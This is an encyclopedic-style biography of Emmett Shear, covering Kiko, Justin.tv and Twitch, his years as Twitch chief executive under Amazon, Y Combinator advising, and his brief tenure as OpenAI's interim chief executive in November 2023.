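# Emmett Shear's career: Justin.tv, Twitch, OpenAI and Softmax

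## How did Shear and the other founders turn Justin.tv into Twitch?

Emmett Shear (born 1983) is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the video site Justin.tv, which went on air in 2007. He became chief executive of the company behind the site in August 2011 and ran it until March 2023. The company changed its name to Twitch in 2014. In November 2023 he was interim chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for about 72 hours. He now runs Softmax, a company that studies AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have goals and act in ways that are good for people. Shear became known for his work in live streaming, which is sending video over the internet as it is filmed. He got his start through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that gives new companies a small investment and advice in exchange for shares, and he became a part-time partner there in 2011.

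### A calendar, an auction and a worse idea

Shear and Justin Kan had been friends since childhood in Seattle. Both went to Yale, where Shear finished a computer science degree in 2005, and that year they joined the first group of founders funded by Y Combinator. They built Kiko, a web calendar that looked a lot like Microsoft's Outlook. Kan said in a talk from about 2010, which appears in ZURB's *Justin.tv*, that they launched Kiko in February 2006 and Google released a very similar calendar a month later. The Mail & Guardian put Google's test version in April. Google's calendar worked with Gmail, which Kiko's early users already had. Kan and Shear spent about six months looking for something else to do with Kiko and found nothing, which Kan blamed partly on neither of them using a calendar.

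So they put Kiko up for sale on eBay. Noss (2006), in *Why We Bought Kiko.com*, announced that the internet company Tucows had placed the winning bid on 26 August 2006, though some biographies name eBay as the buyer. Om.co reported when the auction closed that the price was $258,100, more than five times the $50,000 that Kiko had borrowed from early investors. Tucows wanted a calendar for its email service and estimated that building an equivalent would take one person two to three years. Noss agreed with the founders that Kiko was a feature and not a business. He also thought it would have sold for perhaps ten times as much if Kan and Shear had come with it, but they had clearly lost interest in calendars.

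They next pitched Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, a service for turning a blog into a printed magazine. Graham didn't like it and asked what else they had. Kan had been telling everyone he met that somebody should broadcast his own life around the clock and see what happened. Robert Morris, an MIT professor who also worked with Y Combinator, was in the room, and Kan remembered him replying, "I'll fund that just to see you make a fool of yourself." The show launched online with $50,000 of outside money, according to MIT Technology Review (2007).

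Justin.tv has two founding dates because the founders worked on it for about five months before the site went live on 19 March 2007. In his 2023 farewell post, quoted by TechPowerUp, Shear counted from October 2006, when he, Kan and their Yale friend Michael Seibel drove across the country to San Francisco.

Seibel had only come along for the drive. In a 2017 talk reported by Singapore Management University, he recalled telling Kan that the plan was the dumbest idea he had ever heard. He went home to Washington, but Kan then sent him a document of about sixteen pages in which Kyle Vogt, an MIT engineering student, explained how to build a mobile live camera. Seibel sold his belongings and moved into the living room. In the farewell post, which Mediaweek's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear announces he is stepping down as CEO* (2023) quotes at length, Shear wrote that he had thought the company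 would probably fail within a year, after which he would start his "real startup".

Kan wore the camera, and later took on project management and technical hiring. Seibel was chief executive and raised the money. Vogt built the video system. Shear was chief technology officer, but his co-founders disagree about which part of the software he handled. Kan said in 2010 that it was the front end, the part that users see, while Seibel said in 2017 that it was the back end. Kan was speaking while all four still worked there, so his version is probably more accurate, but the division of work can't have been very strict. Kan also remembered Shear and Vogt staying up all night when the launch traffic broke the site, and then sleeping about three hours a day for a week. Seibel recalled Shear working hard on Vogt's video system one weekend after it had crashed. Vogt was out of reach at Lake Tahoe, and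 Seibel finally got a message to him by ordering a pizza to his door.

### Why live video was hard, and what it cost

The first rig was a computer in a backpack and weighed 30 pounds with batteries. A camera on Kan's cap fed an encoder, and the computer split the video across several mobile data cards because no single card could handle it. A server put the pieces back together. The founders had no direct way to get the result into Flash, the format that browsers could play, so they had a second machine record its own screen and encode the picture again. Early on, the system ran for about three minutes before something broke.

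The press loved Justin.tv, and between March and October 2007 the site drew 200,000 to 300,000 visitors a month by Kan's figures, but they did not stay. "We're not that interesting," the founders concluded. Visitors kept asking how to make their own broadcasts, and by late May, ten weeks after the launch, Kan and his partners had announced that they would open the site to others. The work took until October. Kan then switched off his camera, and anyone with a webcam could broadcast for free, as 4rfv's *Justin.tv Licence On2 Technologies' Encoding Solution* (2007) reported that month.

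An open platform made the engineering much harder. Vogt explained why in an interview of about 2010, High Scalability's *Justin.tv's Live Video Broadcasting Architecture*. A site that plays recorded video can oversell its capacity, because the viewer's player stores some seconds of video in advance and keeps playing through brief shortages. Live video has no such reserve, so if demand exceeds capacity for even a fraction of a second, every viewer sees the picture freeze at once and complains in the chat. Vogt also wanted the delay between broadcaster and viewer to be under a quarter of a second, because people can't hold a conversation with a longer delay. Since crowds arrive without warning, his team wrote a program called Usher that tracked how fast each stream was gaining viewers and copied the popular ones from server to server in as little as three seconds.

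Whether Justin.tv could make money depended on how it bought bandwidth. Around 2007 the company calculated that each customer would cost 13.5 cents through a content delivery network (a firm that rents out servers for distributing files and video), 0.74 cents on Amazon's cloud, and 0.17 cents in its own data centres. Amazon's cloud was cheap enough but could not send more than 300 megabits a second for the company, and by the time of the interview Justin.tv was averaging 150 times that. So the company moved from Amazon to the delivery network Akamai and then to its own machines, which it connected directly to the networks of internet providers, often without either side paying the other. Beet.TV (2009) reported that in December the company had 250 servers in four American locations and 35 million users, about 70 percent of them outside the United States.

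By 2010 Justin.tv had raised $7.2 million in venture capital. According to a profile in *Inc.* magazine, excerpted by Y Combinator, it had 31 million visitors and 50 million hours of video a month, but no profit. Seibel recalled that copyright ruled out most of what people wanted to share. At the low point the company took in $750,000 a month and spent $1 million. The founders shut all 40 employees in a back room until they had filled a whiteboard with ways to earn or save money, and by the end of that year the company was $1 million in the black. In his talk as reported, Seibel dated the losses to August 2011, but he also placed the recovery before the creation of Twitch, which opened in June 2011. The crisis therefore more likely happened in 2010.

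### How gaming became the business

People had been broadcasting video games on Justin.tv for years. Seibel said these broadcasts made up about a tenth of the traffic and that the founders had ignored them. Shear noticed that players were going to elaborate lengths to connect their equipment to the site, as the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported, and that game broadcasts were the only thing on Justin.tv he enjoyed watching. Kan said in his 2010 talk that he liked them too, but the priorities he listed for the company that year included mobile phones and data-driven development, not gaming.

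Gideon Yu, a former finance chief of Facebook, forced a choice when he visited the founders and told them the company would be dead within three years if nothing changed. According to the newsletter Monolith, Seibel then led a team working on mobile video, while Shear and Kevin Lin led one working on gaming, which took about nine months to launch. The founders asked investors which idea was better, and Seibel said all of them preferred mobile.

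Shear liked watching games, but neither he nor anyone else at the company knew anything about broadcasting them. So he interviewed the people he wanted as users, which he had not done for Kiko or Justin.tv. He described the method in a 2014 lecture at Stanford, transcribed in Y Combinator's *How to Run a User Interview with Emmett Shear* (2014). The lecture was part of a course run by Sam Altman, whom Shear would briefly replace at OpenAI nine years later. Shear's team decided to concentrate on broadcasters, because viewers follow a broadcaster they like from site to site. The team spent weeks identifying anonymous streamers on other sites, then talked to them by phone or Skype, without showing them a product or asking whether they would like a new feature. Shear warned that people say yes to that question and then don't use the feature.

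The answers depended on who was talking:

- **Gamers already on Justin.tv**, of whom the team interviewed 12 to 14, wanted small repairs: a way to clear the list of banned users in their chat, or to edit the title of a clip.
- **Gamers on rival sites** wanted to earn a living from streaming and complained that Justin.tv did not share its revenue. They also said that its video was unstable, above all in Europe.
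- **Players who did not stream at all** had computers that were too slow, or preferred to edit a perfect video for YouTube. Korean professionals feared that rivals would study their practice sessions.

Shear mostly set aside requests from his own users, because they already put up with the site's faults, so those faults could not be holding it back. He first pursued streamers on rival sites, who already streamed and only had to switch. He also needed quick results, because the company, he said, would have cancelled the project if it had not grown 25 percent every month, a rate that multiplies an audience more than fourteenfold in a year. The team focused on stable video, reach outside the United States and a subscription program that let streamers earn money. To help people who were not yet streaming, it bought computers for some of them, worked with the makers of broadcasting software, and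 eventually built streaming into the Xbox and the PlayStation 4. When a fix was ready, the team went back to the people who had raised the problem, and they were the first to move over.

The subscriptions reversed the company's earlier position. In his 2010 talk, Kan had said in answer to a question that the company had no plans to share revenue with broadcasters, because the sums would be disappointing and paying people for something makes it less fun. That was reasonable for the amateurs chatting to their friends whom Justin.tv was then courting, but wrong for gamers who streamed for hours every day. Kan had also praised the company's new habit of logging every click, but Shear complained in the lecture that such data had never helped them decide where to go next. Shear was looking back on a success, weeks after the sale to Amazon, and gaming had a following on the site before he interviewed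 anyone. Still, the interviews explain why Twitch paid its streamers when Justin.tv had not.

TwitchTV opened on 6 June 2011, during the E3 games fair in Los Angeles. It started with 3.2 million users from Justin.tv and had eight million monthly visitors by the start of August, according to TechRadar's *From spin-off to 1 million streamers*.

### Shear takes over, and Amazon buys

The mobile project had produced Socialcam, a video-sharing app with a million downloads in its first four months. On 29 August 2011 the founders separated it from Justin.tv. MediaPost's *Justin.tv Spinning Off Socialcam* reported that Seibel left with a few engineers to run it, and Shear moved up from chief technology officer to chief executive of Justin.tv. Socialcam later sold for $60 million, according to Seibel, a sixteenth of what Twitch would sell for.

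Twitch remained part of Justin.tv, although writers often call it a spin-off; Socialcam did become a separate company. In remarks collected in Nathan Wailes' *Justin.tv / Twitch.tv / Socialcam*, Shear described Twitch as a complete change of direction for Justin.tv, with the same team and shareholders. The parent company kept the name Justin.tv, Inc. until February 2014, when it became Twitch Interactive. Shear had led the company, including Twitch, since August 2011, but some biographies count his time running Twitch from the 2014 name change. The "16 years" in headlines about his departure are counted from the drive to San Francisco, and Seibel was chief executive for almost the first five.

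Twitch raised $15 million from Bessemer Venture Partners in September 2012, when it had more than 20 million viewers. By early 2014 it had 45 million viewers a month and accounted for 1.8 percent of American internet traffic at peak hours, ahead of Hulu at 1.7 percent and Amazon at 1.2, according to Streaming Media's *Twitch Is a Billion Dollar Surprise Even for Video Insiders*. Amazon (2014) stated that more than 55 million visitors watched over 15 billion minutes in July 2014, which comes to about four and a half hours each.

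The company closed Justin.tv on 5 August 2014 to put all its resources into Twitch. AppAdvice's *Twitch switches Justin.tv off amid Google acquisition reports* (2014) noted that Google was then the rumoured buyer, but those talks had faded by the time Amazon announced its purchase on 25 August. The price was $970 million in cash, or $1.1 billion with retention bonuses and other payments, according to sources cited in Lorenzetti's *Amazon to pay $1.1 billion for videogame streaming site Twitch* (2014). Shear stayed on as chief executive. In Engadget's *Twitch confirms sale to Amazon for $970 million* (2014), he said Twitch had sold because Amazon's backing would let it build tools for its streamers and viewers faster than it could alone.

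## What did Shear do as head of Twitch under Amazon, and why did it end?

Shear ran Twitch for eight and a half years after the sale. Amazon gave the company a lot of independence, and in his farewell post Shear thanked Amazon for giving "a product as different as Twitch the room to grow" (Twitch, 2023).

Twitch grew after the sale. Fortune (2024) reported 1.8 billion hours of viewing in January 2024, ten months after Shear left, about seven times the total for the month before the sale. More than 7 million people were streaming each month in October 2021, according to Michigan Public's *Twitch, the popular game streaming service, confirms that its data has been hacked* (2021), and more than 8 million in March 2023, by Shear's count. Sherwood News' *Twitch is cutting subscription paychecks for its biggest streamers* (2022) reported a daily audience of over 30 million and about 100,000 streams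 running at any moment.

People who spoke anonymously to Fortune said Twitch was still unprofitable nine years after Amazon bought it, and its executives complained about the cost of live video even with Amazon's infrastructure. This matters for the disputes below, especially the one over how much streamers should earn.

### How Twitch and its streamers shared the money

Twitch earned money from advertising and a cut of what viewers paid to support streamers. A viewer could subscribe to a channel for $4.99 a month or more and get extras such as special emotes (small pictures used in chat), according to Tubefilter's *Twitch is getting rid of the 70/30 revenue split* (2022). Viewers could also buy subscriptions for one another or tip streamers with Bits, tokens that Twitch sold. Amazon Prime members got a subscription with their membership, and Twitch paid the streamer as if the viewer had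 bought it.

Most streamers received half of their subscription income, but some of the larger ones had contracts that gave them 70 percent. A channel with 1,000 subscribers at $4.99 a month would bring in $4,990 a month before taxes and fees. The streamer would get $3,493 of that under a 70/30 split and $2,495 under a 50/50 split, a difference of $998 a month, or nearly $12,000 a year.

### Harassment

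Shear was chief executive throughout the disputes of 2021 and 2022, but most of the company's public responses came from spokespeople, unsigned blog posts and Dan Clancy. Clancy had joined in 2019 as an executive vice president, Gizmodo reported, and by September 2022 he was president and ran the service day to day. Shear was responsible for what the company did in those years, but it is less clear which decisions he made himself.

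Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch*, published in October 2021, argued that Twitch had been slow to deal with harassment. In "hate raids", abusers used bots to fill streamers' live chats with slurs. By then Twitch had started to do more. It had a plan for investigating streamers accused of abuse away from the site, had given streamers tools for blocking raids, and had sued two people over the raids. Platformer noted that platforms almost never sue their own users. On 29 September 2021 Twitch also published a post about phone and email verification for chat, which makes it harder to run many fake accounts.

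Those tools could do little about the accounts Bloomberg found a year later, which systematically sought out and followed children who were streaming, according to tos.gg's streaming newsletter, *Week of Hell*. Twitch replied in a blog post, which the newsletter described as published rather quietly.

### The data breach

On 6 October 2021 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to about 125 gigabytes of Twitch's internal data. The files included the site's source code and its history, internal security tools, an unreleased Amazon rival to the game store Steam, and reports of what streamers had earned since 2019. Vice checked the payout figures against its own channel and found them accurate. They showed that 81 streamers had earned at least $1 million in a little over two years, and that the top channel, CriticalRole, had earned $9.6 million.

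Twitch said that an error in a server configuration change had let an outsider in. In its final update, Twitch (2021) apologised and said the intruder had not obtained passwords, full card numbers or bank details. It said the leak affected only "a small fraction of users" and that the impact on customers was minimal. It had also reset every stream key, the code that connects a streamer's software to a channel.

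Two former engineers told Platformer that Twitch's security problems went beyond one bad setting. Any engineer could copy all of the company's code, they said, and Twitch had no effective defence against employees who might steal data. One of them still had a staff badge on their account, with extra privileges, more than a year after leaving. They also said that Twitch had kept its own security practices after the sale and that these were generally weaker than Amazon's, so the independence that Shear valued seems to have left it less secure.

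Turkey's data protection authority later came to a similar view, finding that Twitch had not taken adequate security measures before the leak and had assessed the risks poorly. It fined the company 2 million lira, about $58,000, according to Reuters' *Turkey fines Amazon's Twitch 2 million lira for data breach* (2024). The breach affected 35,274 people in Turkey alone, which is a lot of people but still compatible with "a small fraction" of Twitch's users.

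### Gambling streams

Some streamers played online slot machines for hours at a time, and casinos often sponsored them. Fortune (2022) reported that users watched about 244 million hours of gambling in the first half of 2022, more than in all of 2020. Critics worried that the streams led viewers, some of them young, to offshore sites that no American regulator had licensed. One sponsor, Stake.com, was registered in Curaçao and let people bet with cryptocurrency.

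Twitch at first only banned streamers from sharing links and referral codes for sites with slots, roulette or dice games. In August 2022 a spokesperson said the company was taking a "deep-dive look" at gambling, which was "a very small fraction" of what people streamed. Tubefilter (2022) found that hard to reconcile with gambling's rank as the 15th most-watched category, but both descriptions can be right. If viewers were already watching close to 1.8 billion hours a month, gambling made up a little over 2 percent of that, which is enough for a high rank on a site with so many categories.

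Well-known streamers then threatened a boycott. On 20 September 2022 Twitch announced that it would ban streams of slots, roulette and dice sites that had no licence in the United States or in another place with "sufficient consumer protection". Michigan Public (2022) quoted Twitch as saying that some people had got around the ban on links. Twitch still allowed streams of sports betting, fantasy sports and poker. The rule took effect on 18 October, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Twitch announces revised gambling policy* (2022).

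Some streamers were pleased, while others called the exception for licensed sites a half-measure. Fortune (2022) noted that Twitch did not say whether the boycott threat had prompted its decision. Given the timing, the threat probably had some influence, although Twitch had been reviewing its policy since at least August.

### The decision on revenue shares

A bigger argument followed the next day over a request, signed by more than 22,000 people, for Twitch to give every streamer 70 percent of subscription income. PC Gamer's *Twitch refuses to give streamers a better deal, despite pressure from users* traced the campaign to the discovery that some prominent streamers already had such terms. Clancy (2022), in *A Letter from Twitch President Dan Clancy on Subscription Revenue Shares*, rejected the request and cut back the existing deals.

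Clancy admitted that Twitch had kept quiet about the 70/30 contracts and had given them out without consistent criteria, mostly to larger streamers. The company had decided more than a year earlier to begin phasing out new ones. Streamers who already had one would keep 70 percent of their first $100,000 in subscription revenue each year, then drop to the standard rate, which was 50 percent for the cheapest subscriptions and 60 or 70 percent for more expensive ones. If the $100,000 is counted before the split, a streamer whose viewers pay $200,000 a year for the cheapest subscriptions would get $120,000 instead of $140,000. Clancy estimated that about 90 percent of streamers with these contracts earned too little for the change to affect them.

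He gave three reasons for refusing 70/30 to everyone else, and they are not equally good.

- **Fairness.** Clancy thought it wrong to pay streamers on standard contracts different shares according to their size. This is a reason to treat everyone alike, but giving everyone 70 percent would have done that too.
- **Streamers' growing income.** Revenue per hour of viewing had risen 27 percent a year for five years, so that an hour earned a streamer about three times as much as before. Clancy credited products such as gifted and Prime subscriptions and said they had done more for streamers than a larger share would have. Going from 50 to 70 percent raises subscription income by 40 percent, far less than a tripling, so he was right if the products really caused the growth. Streamers could reasonably have wanted both.
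- **Cost.** At the prices Amazon published for its video service, a streamer with 100 viewers at a time who broadcast 200 hours a month would cost more than $1,000 a month. That is about five cents per viewer per hour. Twitch would need its half of about 400 basic subscriptions to cover it, or its 30 percent of nearly 670, leaving advertising aside.

The last reason matters most, because Twitch was losing money. But Clancy used the price Amazon charged outside customers, not what the video cost Twitch. Justin.tv's own data centres had been far cheaper than an outside network, so the actual cost was probably lower.

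Clancy suggested that large streamers make up the loss with advertising. Twitch had begun to pay them up to 55 percent of ad revenue under a new programme. At TwitchCon, the company's convention, Mike Minton, the vice president in charge of monetization, told streamers that they and Twitch were "in this together". Dot Esports doubted that this would comfort those who stood to lose money.

Clancy's name was on the letter, and he wrote "we" throughout, so it is unclear how much of the policy was Shear's idea. The new terms applied only to contracts that came up for renewal after 1 June 2023, and Shear had left by then.

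### Why Shear left

Shear announced his resignation on 16 March 2023 in a post called "16 Years of Twitch". His first child had just been born, and he wanted to be "fully there for my son". "For many years I truly felt Twitch might die without my guidance," he wrote. He said he could consider leaving only because he no longer believed this. He compared Twitch to a 16-year-old who was ready to move out. Clancy became chief executive immediately, and Shear planned to stay on as an adviser.

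Shear said little about the disputes in the post. He told streamers that supporting as many of them as possible had always been the company's main goal, but acknowledged that some "may find it hard to believe". Kotaku described his time in charge as "punctuated by various controversies" but, like Shear, gave his family as the reason he left.

Four days later, Clancy (2023) announced in *An update about our workforce* that Twitch would cut just over 400 jobs. He blamed the economy and said that growth in users and revenue had "not kept pace with our expectations". Liao reported in *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls* that the cuts came to about 15 percent of the staff and were part of 9,000 that Amazon announced the same day. Neither Shear nor Clancy connected the cuts with the change of chief executive. But despite Shear's confidence in Twitch's people and product, the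 company he left was growing more slowly than its managers had planned.

### Advising start-ups at Y Combinator

For part of his time at Twitch, Shear was also a part-time partner at Y Combinator. Paul Graham, under his username pg (2011), posted the firm's announcement, *Welcome Sam, Garry, Emmett, and Justin*, to the discussion site Hacker News on 13 June 2011, a week after TwitchTV opened. The other new part-time partners were Sam Altman, Garry Tan and Justin Kan, so Shear and Altman had a professional connection twelve years before the events at OpenAI.

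Part-time partners advised start-ups just as regular partners did, but for less of the week, according to an announcement that Caldwell quoted in *Y Combinator* when he took the same job. Founders booked sessions with them, called office hours. Some Hacker News readers suspected that the senior partners had become too busy, but Y Combinator evidently replied that the new sessions were in addition to the senior partners' own. Shear advised on product and strategy, according to his Y Combinator profile.

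It is not certain how long Shear held this part-time role. Y Combinator ended the part-time programme sometime in 2016 and moved other partners to an "expert" programme, according to people cited in Engadget's *Tech incubator Y Combinator severs ties with Peter Thiel* (2017). A biography of Shear from the podcast Clearer Thinking, written after November 2023, still lists him in that role. He was advising start-ups again by then, but under a different title.

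On 11 May 2023, eight weeks after Shear resigned from Twitch, Y Combinator welcomed him back as a Visiting Group Partner. Y Combinator invites founders and executives to take this job for one batch, the group of companies it funds together. *Welcome S21 Visiting Group Partners* (Seibel, 2021) describes the work as reading applications, interviewing founders, holding office hours and helping companies prepare for demo day, when they present themselves to investors.

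## Why was Shear chosen to run OpenAI, and what happened in those 72 hours?

In June 2023, three months after he left Twitch, Shear talked about AI on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show. The clip resurfaced in November because he was by then running OpenAI, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI's New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*. He said on the podcast that he accepted the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who thinks that advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. He put his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, at "between 5 and 50" percent, according to the transcript in 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. NDTV's *Emmett Shear, Interim CEO Of OpenAI, Once Referred To AI As "Dangerous"* put the lower end at 2 percent, but 404 Media quoted Shear word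 for word, so 5 is probably right.

Shear argued, roughly, that AI now improves only when people work on it, but that at some point it will have all the skills needed to design AI and will then improve itself quickly and without help. "Intelligence is power", he said, so a system far more intelligent than people could overpower human civilisation. He called that prospect so bad that it "makes global warming not a problem". Shear said he accepted this reasoning, but his figure of 50 percent or less means that he doubted at least one step, because someone who fully accepted every step would end up close to Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

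Shear called the range his "bid-ask spread", a trading term for the gap between the prices at which someone would buy and sell. Taken literally, he would have bet on catastrophe at a price below 5 percent, bet against it above 50 percent, and made no bet in between. The range shows that he took the danger seriously, since even a 5 percent chance of human extinction is enormous. We can't infer from it which number he would have picked if pressed, what period he had in mind, or how much he thought the risk depended on what people did about it.

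He was more definite about what to do. Vice's *'I'm a Doomer'* collected his posts from that year on X, formerly Twitter. In September he wrote that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would be 0, and "I think we should aim for a 1-2 instead." He wanted the slowdown only for human-level AI. On everything else he described himself as "basically e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, though he also said the movement "rejects reality". Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023) noted that he generally opposed regulating technology but considered this kind of intelligence "intrinsically a dangerous thing".

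### How the board could dismiss Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* (Henshall, 2023) explained that the company's main duty under its charter is to humanity, ahead of investors, and that most directors owned no shares. Microsoft had promised $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

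In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders together had enough votes for a majority.

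The board could act without anyone's permission, but it needed the staff to stay and Microsoft to keep paying. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of the promised money and that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres.

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

All times here are Californian.

- **Friday 17 November.** The four directors had signed a document the day before that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, and asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold by China Entrepreneur magazine (中国企业家杂志, 2026). The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Brockman resigned.
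- **Saturday 18 November.** Some of the directors phoned Altman to ask whether he would discuss coming back. He told an interviewer quoted by PC Gamer that he was hurt, angry and at first defiant.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman returned to the office with a guest badge, and Murati tried to rehire him and Brockman. VentureBeat reported that Altman wanted the board to resign and clear him of wrongdoing. The talks failed. The board called Shear, who consulted his family and accepted within hours. Sutskever broke the news to the staff that night, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.
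- **Monday 20 November.** Shear published his plans at about 1 a.m. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back under a new board that included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman gave up theirs.
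- **Wednesday 22 November.** Shear's profile on X now read "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI", as Taylor (2023), in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*, reported.

Reports differ on how many people signed the letter because signatures kept coming in. Henshall counted more than 500 on Monday. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 signatures from roughly 770 employees, and the final count was above 750.

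The 72-hour figure comes from Shear, who wrote on Tuesday night of "~72 very intense hours of work". The time between the announcement of his appointment on Sunday evening and the agreement on Tuesday night was closer to 50 hours.

### Shear's plan, and what he knew

Shear (2023) began his first statement by explaining why he had taken the job at all. He had a nine-month-old son and had been "happily avoiding full time employment", but he felt a duty to help. He called OpenAI's staff impressive and wrote that the board had handled the removal "very badly, which has seriously damaged our trust". For the next 30 days he promised to:

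- hire an independent investigator to examine the whole process and write a full report;
- talk to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as possible and share what he learned;
- rebuild the management team after the departures, so that it could "drive results for our customers".

Depending on what he found, Shear would push for "significant governance changes". This meant he might try to change how the board that had appointed him a few hours earlier ran the company.

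In a postscript, he wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he had checked this before accepting the job. He also said he would have been crazy to take it without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. That can be consistent with his recent wish for AI to slow down by 80 percent or more, because he had asked for slower research into more capable systems, and a company can sell the models it already has. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because sales help pay for the research. He replied "It's important" when someone asked him to restate his position on AI safety.

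Later accounts mostly support the postscript, though the word "specific" matters. In December 2023, Toner said the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). More came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field summarised Toner's testimony as describing a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

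But some of the alleged deceptions were about safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. So the directors seem to have fallen out with Altman over whether they could believe him, including about safety, and not over how cautious OpenAI should be. Shear's sentence is accurate on that reading, but people who took it to mean that safety was irrelevant were wrong. A text Murati sent Altman that weekend suggests that safety played a larger part. She wrote that the directors just didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most work better than people). But she was describing their motives at a very tense moment, and Toner's account under oath deserves more weight.

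### The threat to resign

By Tuesday Bloomberg was reporting, citing people familiar with the matter, that Shear had not received a proper explanation and would leave unless the board gave him one in writing. Horetski, in *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI*, wrote that Shear demanded evidence of wrongdoing, while BusinessDay wrote only that he wanted to know why the board had dismissed Altman. Both relied on Bloomberg, so all three accounts rest on a single anonymously sourced report.

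The report is hard to reconcile with Shear's claim that he had checked the board's reasoning before he accepted. Most likely the directors gave him a general explanation by phone on Sunday, enough for him to rule out a dispute over safety, and he then found he couldn't defend the decision to 700 angry employees without more solid reasons. The report is easier to believe because Nadella testified in 2026 that he never got clarity on why the board removed Altman, according to The Next Web.

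The directors had material they could have shown him. Field reported that Sutskever had given the board a 52-page memo and that Murati had supplied much of the information behind it, including screenshots. By Monday Murati was leading the campaign to bring Altman back, and Sutskever had joined it. The board may have held back because showing Shear the evidence would have exposed them both, although nobody involved has confirmed this in the testimony reported so far. Toner did complain that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had influenced its decision.

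### Why the board picked Shear

Several outlets thought the board chose Shear for his views on AI. Gizmodo wrote that it had "undoubtedly" chosen him because he was a doomer. Tech Newsday suggested that the podcast might help explain the choice. 404 Media thought the appointment made sense given his agreement with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel about rational thinking includes a Quidditch player named Emmett Shear, a cameo that Shear said was a birthday gift. These writers inferred the board's motive from Shear's public remarks and the directors' known worries about AI. The inference is reasonable, but none of them heard it from a director.

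Gizmodo also reported that Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, had turned the job down. This weakens the explanation based on Shear's views, because neither man was known for wanting to slow AI down. If the board did approach them, it was looking for an experienced technology executive who would accept that weekend, and Shear's opinions were at most an advantage.

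The board's reason for needing a new interim chief is clearer, though accounts of this also differ. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the board replaced Murati because she was working to bring Altman back. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to stay on as interim chief unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not realize her own support would have done so. The two accounts are fairly consistent. Murati would not defend the dismissal and the directors would not reverse it, so they needed someone else by Sunday night.

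Murati's texts to Altman show how little the people around her knew about Shear. "New guy is rando twitch guy," she wrote. Field places this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but Shear's appointment was public by Sunday evening in California. The timestamps are probably in Greenwich time, which would put the texts at around 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in California, shortly before the announcement.

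Shear was available, had run a large consumer internet company for more than eleven years, and worried about AI but didn't oppose selling AI products. He also knew Altman from Y Combinator. That combination would have appealed to a board that wanted to reassure customers without giving up its mission. But according to Gizmodo, staff answered the announcement with a rude emoji on Slack, and their letter said that replacing Murati was "against the best interests of the company".

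### How much Shear did to bring Altman back

Shear took some credit for the outcome in his last post as interim chief, writing that he was "deeply pleased" and "glad to have been a part of the solution". He said he had not known at the start what the right path was, but that this one "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders". He did not explain in the post how restoring Altman was the safest option. Perhaps he was thinking of the alternative, in which nearly all of OpenAI's researchers would have moved to Microsoft, beyond the control of any nonprofit board.

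BusinessDay, again citing Bloomberg, wrote that Shear had joined the negotiations for Altman's return within two days of starting. Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that management was in touch with Altman, Shear and the board, according to Business Today's *OpenAi In 'Intense Discussions' To Unify Company* (2023).

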